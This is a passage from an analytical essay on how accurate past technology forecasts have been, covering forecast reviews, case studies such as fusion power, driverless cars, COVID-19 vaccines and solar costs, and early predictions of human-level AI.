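Some of the undated misses don't count as late, because Mullins did not look for a date when someone predicted that a condition would still hold in 2000 and it didn't. But even if only half of the 186 undated misses were late, they would change the balance. If the 236 dated events split evenly between early and late, adding 93 late ones would make 211 of 329 late, or 64 percent.

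The expert forecasts show that scoring only the events that have happened can be misleading. Nearly all of these forecasts came from a study that the RAND Corporation published in 1964, using its new Delphi method. In a Delphi study, experts answer a questionnaire separately, see an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and then revise their own, according to the National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010). When Mullins checked more than 50 years later, 39 of the 58 events had not happened. Half of those that had happened came at least six years before their forecast dates, which on their own would suggest that the experts were too cautious.

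These experts made large errors in both directions. According to Bauman's *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (2020), RAND's own look back at the study, they expected the world population to reach 8 billion by 2100. It had reached 7.8 billion by 2020, so their forecast was about 80 years too late. In the other direction, one panelist expected people to control gravity and use it to lift enemy troops off the ground.

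The scoring rules also create timing errors for forecasts that most people would call right. Mullins treated "within 20 years" as a range and measured the error from its middle, so an event in year 18 counted as a hit but also as eight years late. For "by 2000", Mullins measured from 2000 itself. If someone forecast in 1970 that an event would happen by 2000 and it happened in 1980, the forecast would count as a miss, with a date 20 years too late.

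Mullins also removed 12 forecasts that missed by more than 23 years. Nine of the events came earlier than predicted, and five of those nine had apparently happened before the forecast was made. Removing them was sensible, since some of the forecasters probably meant something else, but it shows how much the average depends on a few doubtful cases.

Only 128 of the 435 forecasts that Mullins checked were about technology. The others covered topics such as population, the economy and energy, and Mullins does not give timing errors for technology separately. Technology forecasts succeeded 37 percent of the time, close to the overall rate. Open Philanthropy advises against drawing major conclusions from the study, partly because it treats every forecast as a prediction of when something will first happen. It also doubts the comparison with random guessing, which had an estimated success rate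 of 21 percent. Mullins concluded that every method beat guessing, but expert opinion succeeded only 17 percent of the time, and the test had only failed to show that experts did worse than guessing.

The results for quantitative trends are still useful because they bear on Kokotajlo's argument that the planning fallacy doesn't apply to people who extrapolate a trend. Two-thirds of the events forecast this way had happened, and the median delay was 1.75 years on forecasts of at least ten years. That is a smaller delay than most construction projects have, although the third that hadn't happened could make it larger.

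### Military forecasts and famous futurists

Kott and Perconti, who worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, found that forecasts of military technology did much better. They took 81 forecasts for 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, one of them a novel. Ten experts graded each forecast they felt qualified to judge, from 0 for completely wrong to 1 for completely right. A technology counted as available if any developed country had a tested prototype of it, sold it, or used it, even experimentally. This standard tests whether a technology had arrived, and it is easier to meet than wide adoption by armies.

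The average grade was 0.76. Forecasts about information technology, such as sensors and electronic warfare, averaged 0.87, while those about physical technology, such as weapons and vehicles, averaged 0.65. Albright found a similar gap, so it doesn't seem to be specific to one list of forecasts.

The grade of 0.76 is far above the 14 percent that Fye and colleagues found for long forecasts, but the scoring rules differ too much for a direct comparison. A 1995 forecast for 2020 succeeds under Kott and Perconti's rule if the technology appears before the deadline, but under the 30 percent rule only if it appears between 2012 and 2028.

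Kott and Perconti don't report any timing errors. Most of their forecasts predicted that a technology would be available by 2020, so a miss usually means the forecaster was too early or the technology will never come. A few predicted that a technology would not be available. One source expected no laser weapons on ground or air platforms, while two others expected an aircraft laser that could destroy other aircraft. The paper came out in 2018, so some of the technologies it marked as missing still had two years to arrive.

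Even the overall direction of the error is unclear, because Kott and Perconti removed the forecasters' qualifications, turning statements such as "it is possible, if sufficient progress is made" into plain predictions. The forecasts were too cautious if the forecasters gave each technology an even chance of arriving by 2020, since about half should then have been missing, but too optimistic if they were 95 percent sure. Kott and Perconti also acknowledge that they didn't count technologies that arrived unpredicted, though they consider failing to predict a technology just as serious an error.

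Another long-running record comes from TechCast, a forecasting project that predicts when 30 percent of potential users in industrialized countries will have adopted a technology, so it measures deployment. At ten years, its forecasts varied by "+3/-1 years" on average. If plus means late, the late errors were larger than the early ones, but we can't tell from the figure how many forecasts were late and how many were early.

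Well-known futurists did far worse than Kott and Perconti's sources. Dan Luu, a software engineer and essayist, graded people from Wikipedia's list of futurists whose predictions were old enough to check. Patrick Dixon was right 10 percent of the time, Ray Kurzweil 7 percent and Michio Kaku 3 percent. Several others made predictions too vague to grade. Luu also graded people he remembered as good predictors, such as the programmer Steve Yegge, who scored 50 percent. Luu admits that choosing them from memory could introduce bias.

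Accuracy scores depend heavily on who assigns them. Kurzweil's supporters put his accuracy at 86 percent, counting 127 of 147 predictions as correct or essentially correct. Luu checked the list they cited and arrived at 7 percent. *Dan Luu on Futurist Predictions*, a response to Luu's essay, favors a quite different way of evaluating track records.

Luu reports only hit rates, but his descriptions suggest that many of the misses were too early. In 2001, for example, Kurzweil predicted that within ten years medical progress would add more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year. He said it was already adding almost half a year, but the actual gain was about 0.3 years worldwide and 0.2 in the United States. In 2016 he expected the gain to pass one year by 2029, so his predicted date had moved 18 years later in 15 years. According to Luu, futurists often round current progress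 up and then assume it will keep accelerating.

That is a different error from the planner's. Kurzweil overstated a trend he was following, whereas a planner imagines the steps of their own project. Luu's results are also a poor guide to how accurate surveyed researchers would be, because Luu scored famous futurists, and bold predictions help futurists become famous.

### The short run and the long run

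A popular maxim, often called Amara's law after the futurist Roy Amara, holds that people overestimate what technology will do in the short run and underestimate what it will do in the long run. If this were true of arrival dates, duration ratios would be above 1 for short forecasts and below 1 for long ones. A reader of an AI survey would then have reason to lengthen a 5-year forecast and shorten a 40-year one.

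The reviews give little support for this. Fye and colleagues found that long forecasts were less accurate than short ones, but their overall balance of early and late forecasts doesn't show whether the direction of the errors changed with length. Mullins found only a slight slope when plotting timing errors against forecast length, attributed to the 12 removed cases. All of those forecasts covered at least ten years, so they can't be used to test the short run. Kahn and Wiener looked 33 years ahead and, contrary to the maxim, expected too much.

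Censoring can also make the maxim look true when it is false. Suppose forecasters made many predictions 20 years ago, some for 5 years ahead and some for 40, and the true median ratio of actual to forecast time is 1.3 for both, with a log standard deviation of 0.7. By now, about 95 percent of the events in the short forecasts have happened, with a median ratio of 1.24, but only about 9 percent of those in the long forecasts have, with a median ratio of 0.39. A researcher who scores only completed events will find that short forecasts were too early and long ones much too late, although technologies of both kinds typically take 30 percent longer than forecast.

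The maxim may be more accurate about a technology's effects than about when it arrives. Suppose 1 percent of households own a new device and the share doubles every year, while a forecaster expects it to rise by 10 percentage points a year from zero. The forecast is too high after three years (30 percent, against an actual 8 percent) and too low after six (60 percent, against 64 percent). But the device had already arrived when the forecast began, so the example doesn't show whether a forecast of when a technology will first work should be moved earlier or later.

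## Technologies that arrived late and technologies that arrived early

Large collections of old forecasts can't easily show why one technology comes late and another early, so this section looks closely at a few technologies. Fusion power, crewed flight to Mars and driverless cars have all taken longer than their developers forecast. The first two still haven't arrived, so their duration ratios are minimums. Powered flight, nuclear energy, the human genome sequence, COVID-19 vaccines and cheap solar power came sooner than well-informed people expected.

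### Fusion power

The joke that fusion is always 30 years away describes a forecast date that gets one year later every year. Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023), in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, checked the joke against 45 publications from 1985 to 2022. They treated the first plant to supply a grid and the first commercial plant as separate milestones, and fitted curves to the number of years away that the publications mentioned.

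The curve fitted by Takeda and colleagues put the first fusion plant 19.3 years away in 1992, 28.3 in 2002, 27.8 in 2012 and 17.8 in 2022, which implies arrival in about 2011, 2030, 2040 and 2040. The expected date slipped by almost 30 years over the first two decades, then did not change over the third, as it should if a project is on schedule. Takeda and colleagues instead conclude that progress is accelerating and that the joke about fusion always being decades away is wrong. No fusion plant supplies a grid in late 2026, so the 1992 figure has a duration ratio of at least 34/19.3, or 1.76.

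The data are rough. About a dozen of the quotations are versions of the joke. Takeda and colleagues included them on the assumption that people who repeat "50 years" more or less believe it. Other quotations are lower bounds, such as a correct statement in 2000 that fusion was "at least" 25 years away. The curve for the first plant explains only a third of the variation. Takeda is also chief strategist of a fusion startup, according to Gizmodo.

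Few of the publications gave a date that has since passed, and two that did were wrong. One from 2005 gave 2025 as the target for a demonstration plant, and one from 2016 put commercial fusion electricity at probably ten years away. In *Fusion power's future* (2022), the physicist Peter Turchi recalls similar promises from 60 years in the field. When the research programs were 10 years old, a reactor was supposedly 10 years away, and when they were 30 years old, it was supposedly 30 years away.

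Some early forecasts depended on funding that never came. In 1976 the US Energy Research and Development Administration published a plan for fusion under several budgets. It projected a demonstration reactor by about 1990 with the largest budget and by about 2005 with a moderate one, while the smallest budget might never produce a reactor. Funding rose for a few years and then fell, eventually below the smallest budget in the plan. We can't tell whether the planners judged the technical work correctly, because it was never funded as planned.

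Much of the public effort also depends on a single machine, ITER, an experimental reactor that a group of governments is building in France. In 2020 its schedule put a self-heating fusion reaction in 2035 at the earliest. In 2024 its managers moved operation with full fusion fuel to 2039. Europe's plans for a power plant have slipped too. A 2012 roadmap aimed for fusion electricity by 2050, but as of 2019 the demonstration plant was due to start in the 2050s.

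### Crewed flight to Mars

In September 1969, two months after the first Moon landing, a group advising President Nixon, which included NASA's head, reported that NASA could land people on Mars within 15 years. Nobody has landed there 57 years later, so the ratio of actual to forecast time is at least 3.8. Like the 1976 fusion plan, the forecast is a poor test of technical judgment, because it described what NASA could do with enough money and Nixon turned down the program.

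Elon Musk's dates for SpaceX are a better test, because the company kept working on the rocket. In a 2017 talk, later printed in the journal *New Space*, Musk said he planned to land cargo on Mars in 2022 and send people in 2024. Neither has happened, so the ratios of actual to predicted time are at least 1.8 and 1.3. Musk called the dates aspirational, which makes them closer to targets than to median forecasts.

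Outsiders who thought they were being careful were also too optimistic. In January 2018 Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and founder of several robot companies, predicted that people would reach Mars no earlier than 2032 and settle there permanently no earlier than 2036. These dates were far more cautious than Musk's. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (July 2026), Brooks called them "wildly optimistic" and thought he had fallen for the hype.

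### Driverless cars

Driverless cars show how long deployment can take after a technology first arrives. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks recalls a 1987 talk about a car that drove itself on a freeway near Munich. In September 2012, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said you could count on one hand the years until ordinary people could experience self-driving cars. Google's car project, which became Waymo, opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. If Brin's forecast is taken as five years, the actual wait of about eight years was 1.6 times as long.

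Whether that counts as arrival depends on what "driverless" means. When a Waymo car gets stuck, a remote worker can give it guidance. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) argues that the executives of the 2010s promised cars that needed no such help. Brooks tracks 20 of their predictions, 18 of which had come due by the end of 2025, and counts none as fulfilled. Brin's ratio is already at least 2.8 by that standard, though some of the 18 predictions came true late under a looser standard that allows remote help.

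Relying on remote help can work for a small driverless car service but hold back a large one. On December 20, 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars can treat a dark light as a stop sign, but they sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day, and requests came in faster than staff could answer them. Waiting cars blocked intersections until Waymo suspended the service.

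Forecasts of wide deployment were much less accurate. In April 2019 Musk, who also runs the carmaker Tesla, said more than a million robotaxis would be on the road the following year. More than seven years later there are still far fewer than a million, so the ratio is at least 4.5.

Waymo has grown quickly all the same. It operated in five cities at the end of 2025 and in 14 by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Some of the newest services were open only to selected riders at first. In October, Waymo announced that anyone could now use the service in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa (Waymo, 2026, *From the road*). In California alone, it gave about 357,000 rides a week in September (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Nearly half the miles its cars drove there were without a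 passenger, which makes each paid ride more expensive to provide.

The fleet is still tiny. Brooks puts Waymo's licensed fleet in San Francisco at about 4,000 vehicles, and even 26,000 would be about 0.01 percent of the cars in the United States. A 2012 forecast that driverless taxis would be common by 2020 would have been badly wrong, even though they did exist by then.

### Brooks's scorecard

Brooks has graded his 2018 predictions every January and plans to continue until 2050. Few forecasters do this, and even fewer keep the original wording, as he does. In 2026 he judged that his predictions had held up well but were "a little too optimistic" overall, although many readers in 2018 had thought him very pessimistic.

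His record looks better than it would if he had given medians. Most of his predictions give a "no earlier than" date, so they can fail only if something happens before that date. For example, he said electric cars would make up 30 percent of US car sales no earlier than 2027. Their share in 2025 was below 8.5 percent, so the prediction was safe, as it would have been if electric car sales had fallen to zero.

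The predictions with a latest date are more informative, though there are only a few. Brooks expected suborbital tourist flights more than once a week by 2026. One of the two companies offering such flights stopped flying in 2024 to build a new vehicle, and in January 2026 the other paused its flights for two years to work on Moon landings. Brooks also predicted that a "next big thing" in AI would emerge between 2023 and 2027, without knowing what it would be. Large language models fit that prediction, and he admits that the date was lucky.

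Brooks's clearest miss in the other direction was a driverless taxi service that would pick people up and drop them off anywhere within part of a major city. He predicted it would arrive no earlier than 2032. By 2024 Waymo had a service in San Francisco that, in his words, "looks and feels like this". It came 6 years after his forecast instead of at least 14, a ratio of 0.43 or less. Brooks doesn't concede the miss, because the service uses remote workers and the cars don't always stop where he asks.

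He was more confident in a related prediction, that such services would reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities no earlier than 2028, even though he counted cars with remote help, which made the prediction easier to refute. Waymo would have to grow fivefold in 2027 to go from ten cities to 50. By September 2026 it had reached 14 cities, still far short of 50.

Brooks distinguishes four speeds of progress and attributes his own and other people's errors to seeing progress at one speed and expecting it at another. He estimates that a new research idea takes 10 to 20 years to become a solid laboratory demonstration, while hype can appear within months. Software typically takes 20 years or more to spread widely, and hardware takes longer. Reshaping the economy takes more than 50 years of large-scale use. In *Deployment at scale takes decades*, he cites some of his own research from 40 years earlier,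 which took 30 years to start becoming practical.

When a reader asked whether these cycles were getting shorter, Brooks answered that people always think this time is different. That is a fair warning but not evidence, since he chose the examples himself and most of them are slow.

### Flight, nuclear energy and the genome

The people doing the work can also be far too pessimistic. In a speech to the Aéro-Club de France in November 1908, Wilbur Wright confessed that he had told his brother Orville in 1901 that people would not fly for 50 years. The brothers flew in December 1903, so the ratio of actual to predicted time was about 0.05. Wilbur said he had distrusted himself and avoided all predictions ever since.

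Wilbur Wright's 1901 forecast came after a disappointing summer, when the brothers' glider produced much less lift than published tables had led them to expect. That autumn they built a wind tunnel, tested about 200 wing shapes and found better figures. Wilbur had treated a solvable problem as a sign of how hard the whole task was. But we know of the forecast only from his recollection seven years later, and he may have been expressing gloom more than making an estimate.

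In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford told a scientific meeting that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". He gave no date. The physicist Leo Szilard, annoyed by a newspaper report of the speech, soon thought of a chain reaction, in which each split atom releases particles that split more atoms. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago produced a chain reaction in December 1942, nine years after the speech.

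Rutherford was right about the method he had in mind. Firing particles at atoms one at a time used far more energy than it released. His mistake was to assume that no other method would work either. Nobody discovered that uranium atoms could split until the end of 1938. Rutherford gave no date, so we can't calculate a duration ratio.

Nuclear energy arrived early but spread much less than its promoters expected. The US Atomic Energy Commission once anticipated that the country would have more than 1,000 reactors operating by 2000, but it had 104. A forecaster who predicted too late a date for the first reactor could therefore still have overestimated how many would be operating by 2000.

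Of the early cases, the human genome sequence is the closest to an ordinary project, because it had a formal schedule. The Human Genome Project began in October 1990 with a 15-year plan and was declared complete in April 2003, after 12.5 years, so its ratio of actual to planned time was 0.83. By late 1998 it had finished less than a tenth of the sequence, and a straight-line extrapolation would have put completion decades late. But sequencing was quickly getting faster and cheaper, and in 1998 a private company, Celera, announced that it would finish by 2001. The public project then brought its own target forward from 2005 to 2003.

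The ratio depends on the definition of "complete". The 2003 sequence left out about 8 percent of the genome, mostly repetitive stretches that the machines of the time could not read. In 2022, researchers published the first gapless human genome, which did not include a Y chromosome. If the 2022 genome counts as completion, the ratio for the 15-year plan is 2.1.

### COVID-19 vaccines

Experts overestimated how long a COVID-19 vaccine would take, even though most of them were trying to be optimistic. In March 2020 Anthony Fauci, whose institute was helping to develop the Moderna vaccine, told Congress that a vaccine would take a year to a year and a half. US regulators authorized the first one nine months later, in December. The ratio of actual to predicted time is 0.6, using the middle of Fauci's range.

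Kane, Kimmelman and colleagues (2020), in *Expert Forecasts of COVID-19 Vaccine Development Timelines*, asked 28 vaccine experts in late June 2020 when a vaccine would be available to the general public. The typical best guess was about September 2021, with a best case of summer 2021. Every adult in the United States was eligible by April 19, 2021, so the actual wait was about 0.65 times the best guess. In much of Africa, the public waited far longer.

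An outside view would have done even worse. The mumps vaccine, often cited as the fastest until then, had taken about four years in the 1960s. Even a forecast matching that record, made in January 2020, would have given a ratio of 0.23. Past vaccines were a misleading reference class because their developers usually spent years raising money, waiting for one trial to end before planning the next, and waiting for enough people to catch the disease. In 2020 governments paid for factories before the trials had results, companies overlapped the stages, and infections were so common that the trials gathered enough cases within months.

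Deployment was also fast. People around the world had received more than eight billion doses by the end of 2021, which is hard to reconcile with Brooks's rule that physical products take decades to spread. His estimate for research fits better, because scientists had been working since around 1990 on the messenger RNA technology used in the first two US vaccines.

### Solar power

Solar power is the best-studied case of a technology progressing faster than forecasters expected. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, compared 2,905 model projections of how fast the investment cost of solar power would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projected fall was 2.6 percent a year, and none reached 6 percent. The cost actually fell by 15 percent a year.

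These rates can be turned into a duration ratio. At 2.6 percent a year, the cost falls by 23 percent in ten years. At 15 percent a year, it falls that far in about 1.6 years. The general formula is

ratio = ln(1 − forecast rate) / ln(1 − actual rate)

which gives 0.16 for the average projection and 0.38 for a rate of 6 percent, faster than any of them. The models weren't trying to predict the most likely outcome, however. They work out how the world could meet a climate target at the least cost, under rules that the modelers choose. The rules often included a lowest possible price for solar and a limit on how fast it could spread, and Way and colleagues found that both always pushed the results toward pessimism.

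Way and colleagues used Wright's law instead, by which costs fall by a fixed percentage each time total production to date doubles:

cost = starting cost × (total production / starting production)^(−*b*)

If costs fall by 20 percent with every doubling, *b* is 0.32. Solar output grew by an average of 44 percent a year for 30 years, so total production doubled about every 1.9 years. At that rate, costs should have fallen by about 11 percent a year. Earlier tests of the method covered 50 technologies and about 6,000 forecasts of up to 20 years, and the errors were about as large as the method had predicted. A forecast made in 2010 with a simple version of the method also came much closer to the 2020 cost of solar than the models did.

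Tests of this kind make Wright's law look easier to use than it is. When Way and colleagues tried it on past solar, wind and battery costs, they used the actual production figures for the later years. A forecaster in 2010 would have had to predict those figures too, and forecasters have done this badly. Woodwell Climate (2026) notes that over 15 years the International Energy Agency repeatedly underestimated how much solar power the world would install.

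Human experts have forecast the costs of energy technologies less accurately than trend models. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, scored both against the 2019 costs of six energy technologies. The models' medians were closer to the real costs, and their ranges contained the real costs much more often. Nearly every forecast from both methods underestimated progress. In an account published by CMCC, a climate research center, one of the researchers cautions that the study covers one period and a set of related technologies. All six technologies benefited from the same climate policies, so the results are closer to one piece of evidence than to six.

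Wind power prices also fell much faster than experts expected between 2015 and 2020. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* reports a 2020 survey in which experts, as a result, expected future costs to be half what experts had predicted in 2015.

Forecasts have remained pessimistic despite many corrections. *Are we too pessimistic?*, by Vatankhah Ghadim, Haas and colleagues, reviewed 40 studies published since 2020. The projections had improved, but the projected cost of building a large US solar plant in 2050 was still 30 percent above the current cost. Social pressure may be part of the reason. Ajay Gambhir, a climate researcher, told Quartz that experts risk "getting laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80 percent fall in ten years, which is equivalent to 15 percent a year. According to Boston University's *Signs of Hope?*, official US projections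 were also too low because they assumed that existing policies would stay in place, while governments kept adding support.

Trend forecasts can be biased even if Kokotajlo is right that they escape the planning fallacy. New technologies tend to spread along an S-curve, slowly at first, then quickly, before levelling off. *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026) found that the usual ways of fitting such a curve underestimate the final level, sometimes even when 30 percent of the growth has already happened.

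### Testing four explanations

The table gives the main forecasts. Where someone forecast a range, the ratio uses its middle.

| Technology | Forecast | Forecaster doing the work? | Outcome | Duration ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fusion plant | Researchers in 1992: about 2011 | Mostly | None by late 2026 | At least 1.76 |
| People on Mars | Nixon's advisers in 1969: within 15 years | Partly | None by late 2026 | At least 3.8 |
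| Driverless rides for the public | Brin in 2012: within 5 years | Yes | 2020, with remote help | 1.6 |
| A million robotaxis | Musk in 2019: 2020 | Yes | Far fewer by late 2026 | At least 4.5 |
| Powered flight | Wilbur Wright in 1901: 50 years | Yes | 1903 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear energy | Rutherford in 1933: "moonshine" | No | Chain reaction in 1942 | None |
| Human genome | Project plan in 1990: 15 years | Yes | 2003, with gaps | 0.83 |
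| First COVID-19 vaccine | Fauci in March 2020: 12 to 18 months | Partly | December 2020 | 0.6 |
| Vaccine for the US public | Experts in June 2020: September 2021 | Mostly not | April 2021 | 0.65 |
| Cheaper solar power | Models from 2010: 2.6% a year | No | 15% a year | 0.16 |

People working on the technology made most of the forecasts that predicted too early a date, as one would expect from the planning fallacy. But Wilbur Wright and the genome planners were also doing the work, and both predicted too late a date.

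If technologies arrive sooner when more groups independently attempt them, the early technologies should have had more attempts than the late ones. The vaccines fit this pattern, with more than 200 candidates in development by the end of 2020, and so does solar power, which had many competing manufacturers. Competition from Celera probably sped up the sequencing of the genome. Driverless cars don't fit, because they arrived late even though dozens of companies were working on them. Those companies all struggled to handle rare situations on the road, and adding teams helps little when they all face the same problem. Flight doesn't fit well either. Others were trying, but the Wrights made the first flight and would have beaten Wilbur's forecast without any rivals.

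Changes in funding explain the largest errors better. Fusion and Mars missions received far less money than planners had assumed, while wartime spending sped up nuclear energy, emergency spending sped up vaccines and subsidies helped solar power. But driverless cars ran late despite billions of dollars in funding. The Wrights spent about $1,000 of their own money, and nine days before they flew, Samuel Langley's aircraft crashed into the Potomac despite $50,000 from the US War Department. Funding also follows success. Governments paid for reactors only after scientists had split uranium, so some of the apparent effect of money is the effect of a discovery.

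The technologies that arrived late mostly depended on one large construction project, and those that arrived early did not. Fusion has waited for ITER, and human missions to Mars have waited for a giant rocket. The Wrights could build a new glider every year, sequencing centers divided the genome among many machines, and factories turn out solar panels by the million. Even the first nuclear reactor was a stack of graphite and uranium that Fermi's team assembled in a few weeks. Driverless cars are the exception, since they ran late without any such project.

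Evidence from outside the eight cases also supports this explanation. Flyvbjerg and Budzier found that solar plants finish on time and nuclear plants very late. *Probabilities of reaching required diffusion of granular energy technologies in European countries* notes that small, modular technologies can spread faster than centralized ones because each purchase is cheaper and less risky. Experts seem to be better at recognizing this quality than at predicting prices. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a 2024 study in which experts rated how complex a design was and how much it had to change for each customer. The researchers converted these ratings into cost forecasts, and the forecast ranges overlapped 83 to 100 percent with actual costs for three energy technologies.

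The need for approval and infrastructure explains delays in deployment better than delays in arrival. Regulators, city governments and a shortage of support staff can all slow the spread of driverless taxis, but none of them kept the technology from working. Covid-19 vaccines also needed approval, and regulators authorized them within weeks of the trial results because a delay would have led to more deaths. Fusion plants and Mars landings haven't reached the stage where approval would be the main obstacle.

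Eight cases are too few to decide between four explanations. If all four were worthless, and each had an even chance of fitting any given case, the chance that at least one would fit seven or more of the eight would be about 13 percent. Dependence on a large project fits seven only if Fermi's reactor counts as a small job. If the reactor counts as part of the Manhattan Project, the explanation fits six, and the chance that at least one of four worthless explanations would fit six or more is 46 percent.

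The cases are also hand-picked. Most are famous because someone was very wrong, which distorts their ratios. They can show that large errors happen in both directions, but not which direction is more common.

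## AI forecasts from the 1950s to the 2016 researcher survey

Predictions of human-level AI have a reputation for being far too early, largely because of a few remarks made between 1957 and 1970. The people who made them had computers millions of times slower than a modern phone, so their errors are a poor guide to how fast AI will progress now. The forecasts are still useful for checking whether the planning fallacy caused those errors.

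### What the founders said

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, said in a 1957 talk that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, so the duration ratio was about 4. In the same talk, Simon said that "in a visible future" machines would handle a range of problems "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". Nobody can score that forecast, because Simon gave no date.

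In his most quoted forecast, Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser, who traced many early predictions to their original sources, points out that Simon expected people to keep plenty of jobs in 1980. Simon thought their advantage would be greatest in work such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. Despite its wording, then, the forecast was not of HLMI, which would make machines cheaper than people at those jobs too.

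In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or about 13 to 30 years, if anyone built one within a century. In 1962 he named 1978 as the year when machines would begin to design better machines and transform science. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine", far better than any person at every intellectual activity, in about 1994, give or take ten years. His date had slipped by 16 years in eight years, even faster than forecasts of fusion power slipped.

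Marvin Minsky, another founder, said cautiously in 1961 that machines "may" surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". He was 33 then and died in 2016. In 1967 he wrote more confidently that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

Minsky probably did not make the boldest forecast attributed to him. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach quoted him in *Life* magazine as expecting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. Bert Raphael, a researcher who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said many of the article's quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. The article also misspells the name of the robot it is about and gives Alan Turing's first name as "Ronald".

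Minsky later said that in 1970 he had agreed with his colleague John McCarthy, who thought an intelligent system would take between four and four hundred years. But the earliest record Muehlhauser could find of Minsky endorsing that range is from 1981, so his view in 1970 is uncertain. Either way, the *Life* quotation shouldn't count as a forecast.

### How common the optimism was

Muehlhauser concludes that hype about AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that people often exaggerate how extreme the best-known predictions were. Many scientists were never convinced. At a 1961 panel discussion, McCarthy told John Pierce, head of research at Bell Labs, that Pierce's picture of computing was almost completely false. Pierce replied that he was "not at all converted". When Minsky offered bets on what computers would eventually do, Pierce asked how long he would have to wait. Claude Shannon, the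 founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came.

Most early papers on AI gave no dates. Muehlhauser suggests that skeptics may have had less reason than enthusiasts to write about the pace of progress, so the surviving forecasts could make the field look more optimistic than it was.

A survey avoids that problem, and the earliest one Muehlhauser found dates from 1972. It asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level. Of these, 27 percent said within 20 years, 32 percent said 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent said more than 50. (The figures add up to 101 because of rounding.)

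These answers were much more cautious than Good's, but almost 60 percent were still too early, because the 50 years ran out in 2022 without such a system. The survey didn't ask how confident the respondents were, and it counts as only one case.

### Was it a planning fallacy?

Like planners, AI's founders underestimated how long progress would take, and they were partly forecasting their own work. McCarthy is the clearest example. According to the roboticist Hans Moravec, he founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade. McCarthy had also organized the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave the field its name. Fifty years later, he said the workshop had fallen short of his expectations mainly because AI was harder than he and his colleagues had thought. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and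 ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) includes the workshop among its five case studies.

But the planning fallacy also requires a plan, and a record of similar projects that the planner ignores. AI's founders had neither, because nobody had built a thinking machine before or could list the steps. They were more like Kahneman and Tversky's expert, who must predict, with no past cases to consult, when someone will cure leukemia.

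They seem to have generalized too much from early successes. Some believed that a program that played excellent chess would reveal the principles behind all intelligent behavior, so they saw progress at chess as progress toward a general machine. A 1982 *Fortune* article, which Muehlhauser quotes, called this the "first-step fallacy", in which people get a simple system working and assume that a useful thinking machine will follow.

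AI researchers also reacted to failure differently from the students in Buehler and colleagues' experiments, who stayed optimistic despite repeatedly missing their predicted dates. After about 1973, few experts discussed the possibility that HLMI might arrive within decades. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about "expert systems", programs that imitated a specialist at one narrow job. Even during that boom, senior researchers held a panel discussion in 1984 to warn against inflated expectations, and coined the term "AI winter" for the collapse they feared. The founders therefore erred in the same direction as people who commit the planning fallacy, but probably for a different reason.

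### Collections of AI predictions

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, examines 95 predictions made between 1950 and 2012. The most common forecast, whatever the decade, was that AI was 15 to 25 years away. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the idea that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from dying. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and they rejected the idea because only 22 percent of those predicted dates fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

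Armstrong and Sotala's most striking finding, that experts' forecasts looked the same as non-experts', was based on an error. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016), Katja Grace of AI Impacts showed that they had misread a column in their spreadsheet. The column recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it, so I. J. Good and several others were counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

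After Armstrong sorted the forecasters correctly, the share who expected AI in 10 to 25 years was 54 percent among people trying to build AGI, 47 percent among futurists, 27 percent among other AI researchers and 13 percent among everyone else. The tendency to predict AI in "about 20 years" therefore remained, but mainly in the first two groups.

Armstrong and Sotala also found that 15 failed predictions had waiting times similar to the rest, and took this as a sign that recent forecasts share the old errors. That inference is weak because a prediction could have failed by 2012 only if its date had already passed, which excludes most forecasts with long waits.

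They were more persuasive about why dates are hard to give. Some progress takes a lot of routine work, which people can estimate fairly well, but some depends on a new idea, and people can't predict when that will come. Their example of a problem that needs a new idea was the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematics problem that had been open since the 19th century. They took its age as a hint that a solution was probably not close.

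### Who gives early dates

AI Impacts sorted an edited version of the same collection by the forecasters' occupations. According to AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, the median dates in predictions made since 2000 were:

| Group | Median date for human-level AI |
|---|---|
| Futurists | 2031 |
| AGI researchers | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 2051 |
| Others | 2101 |

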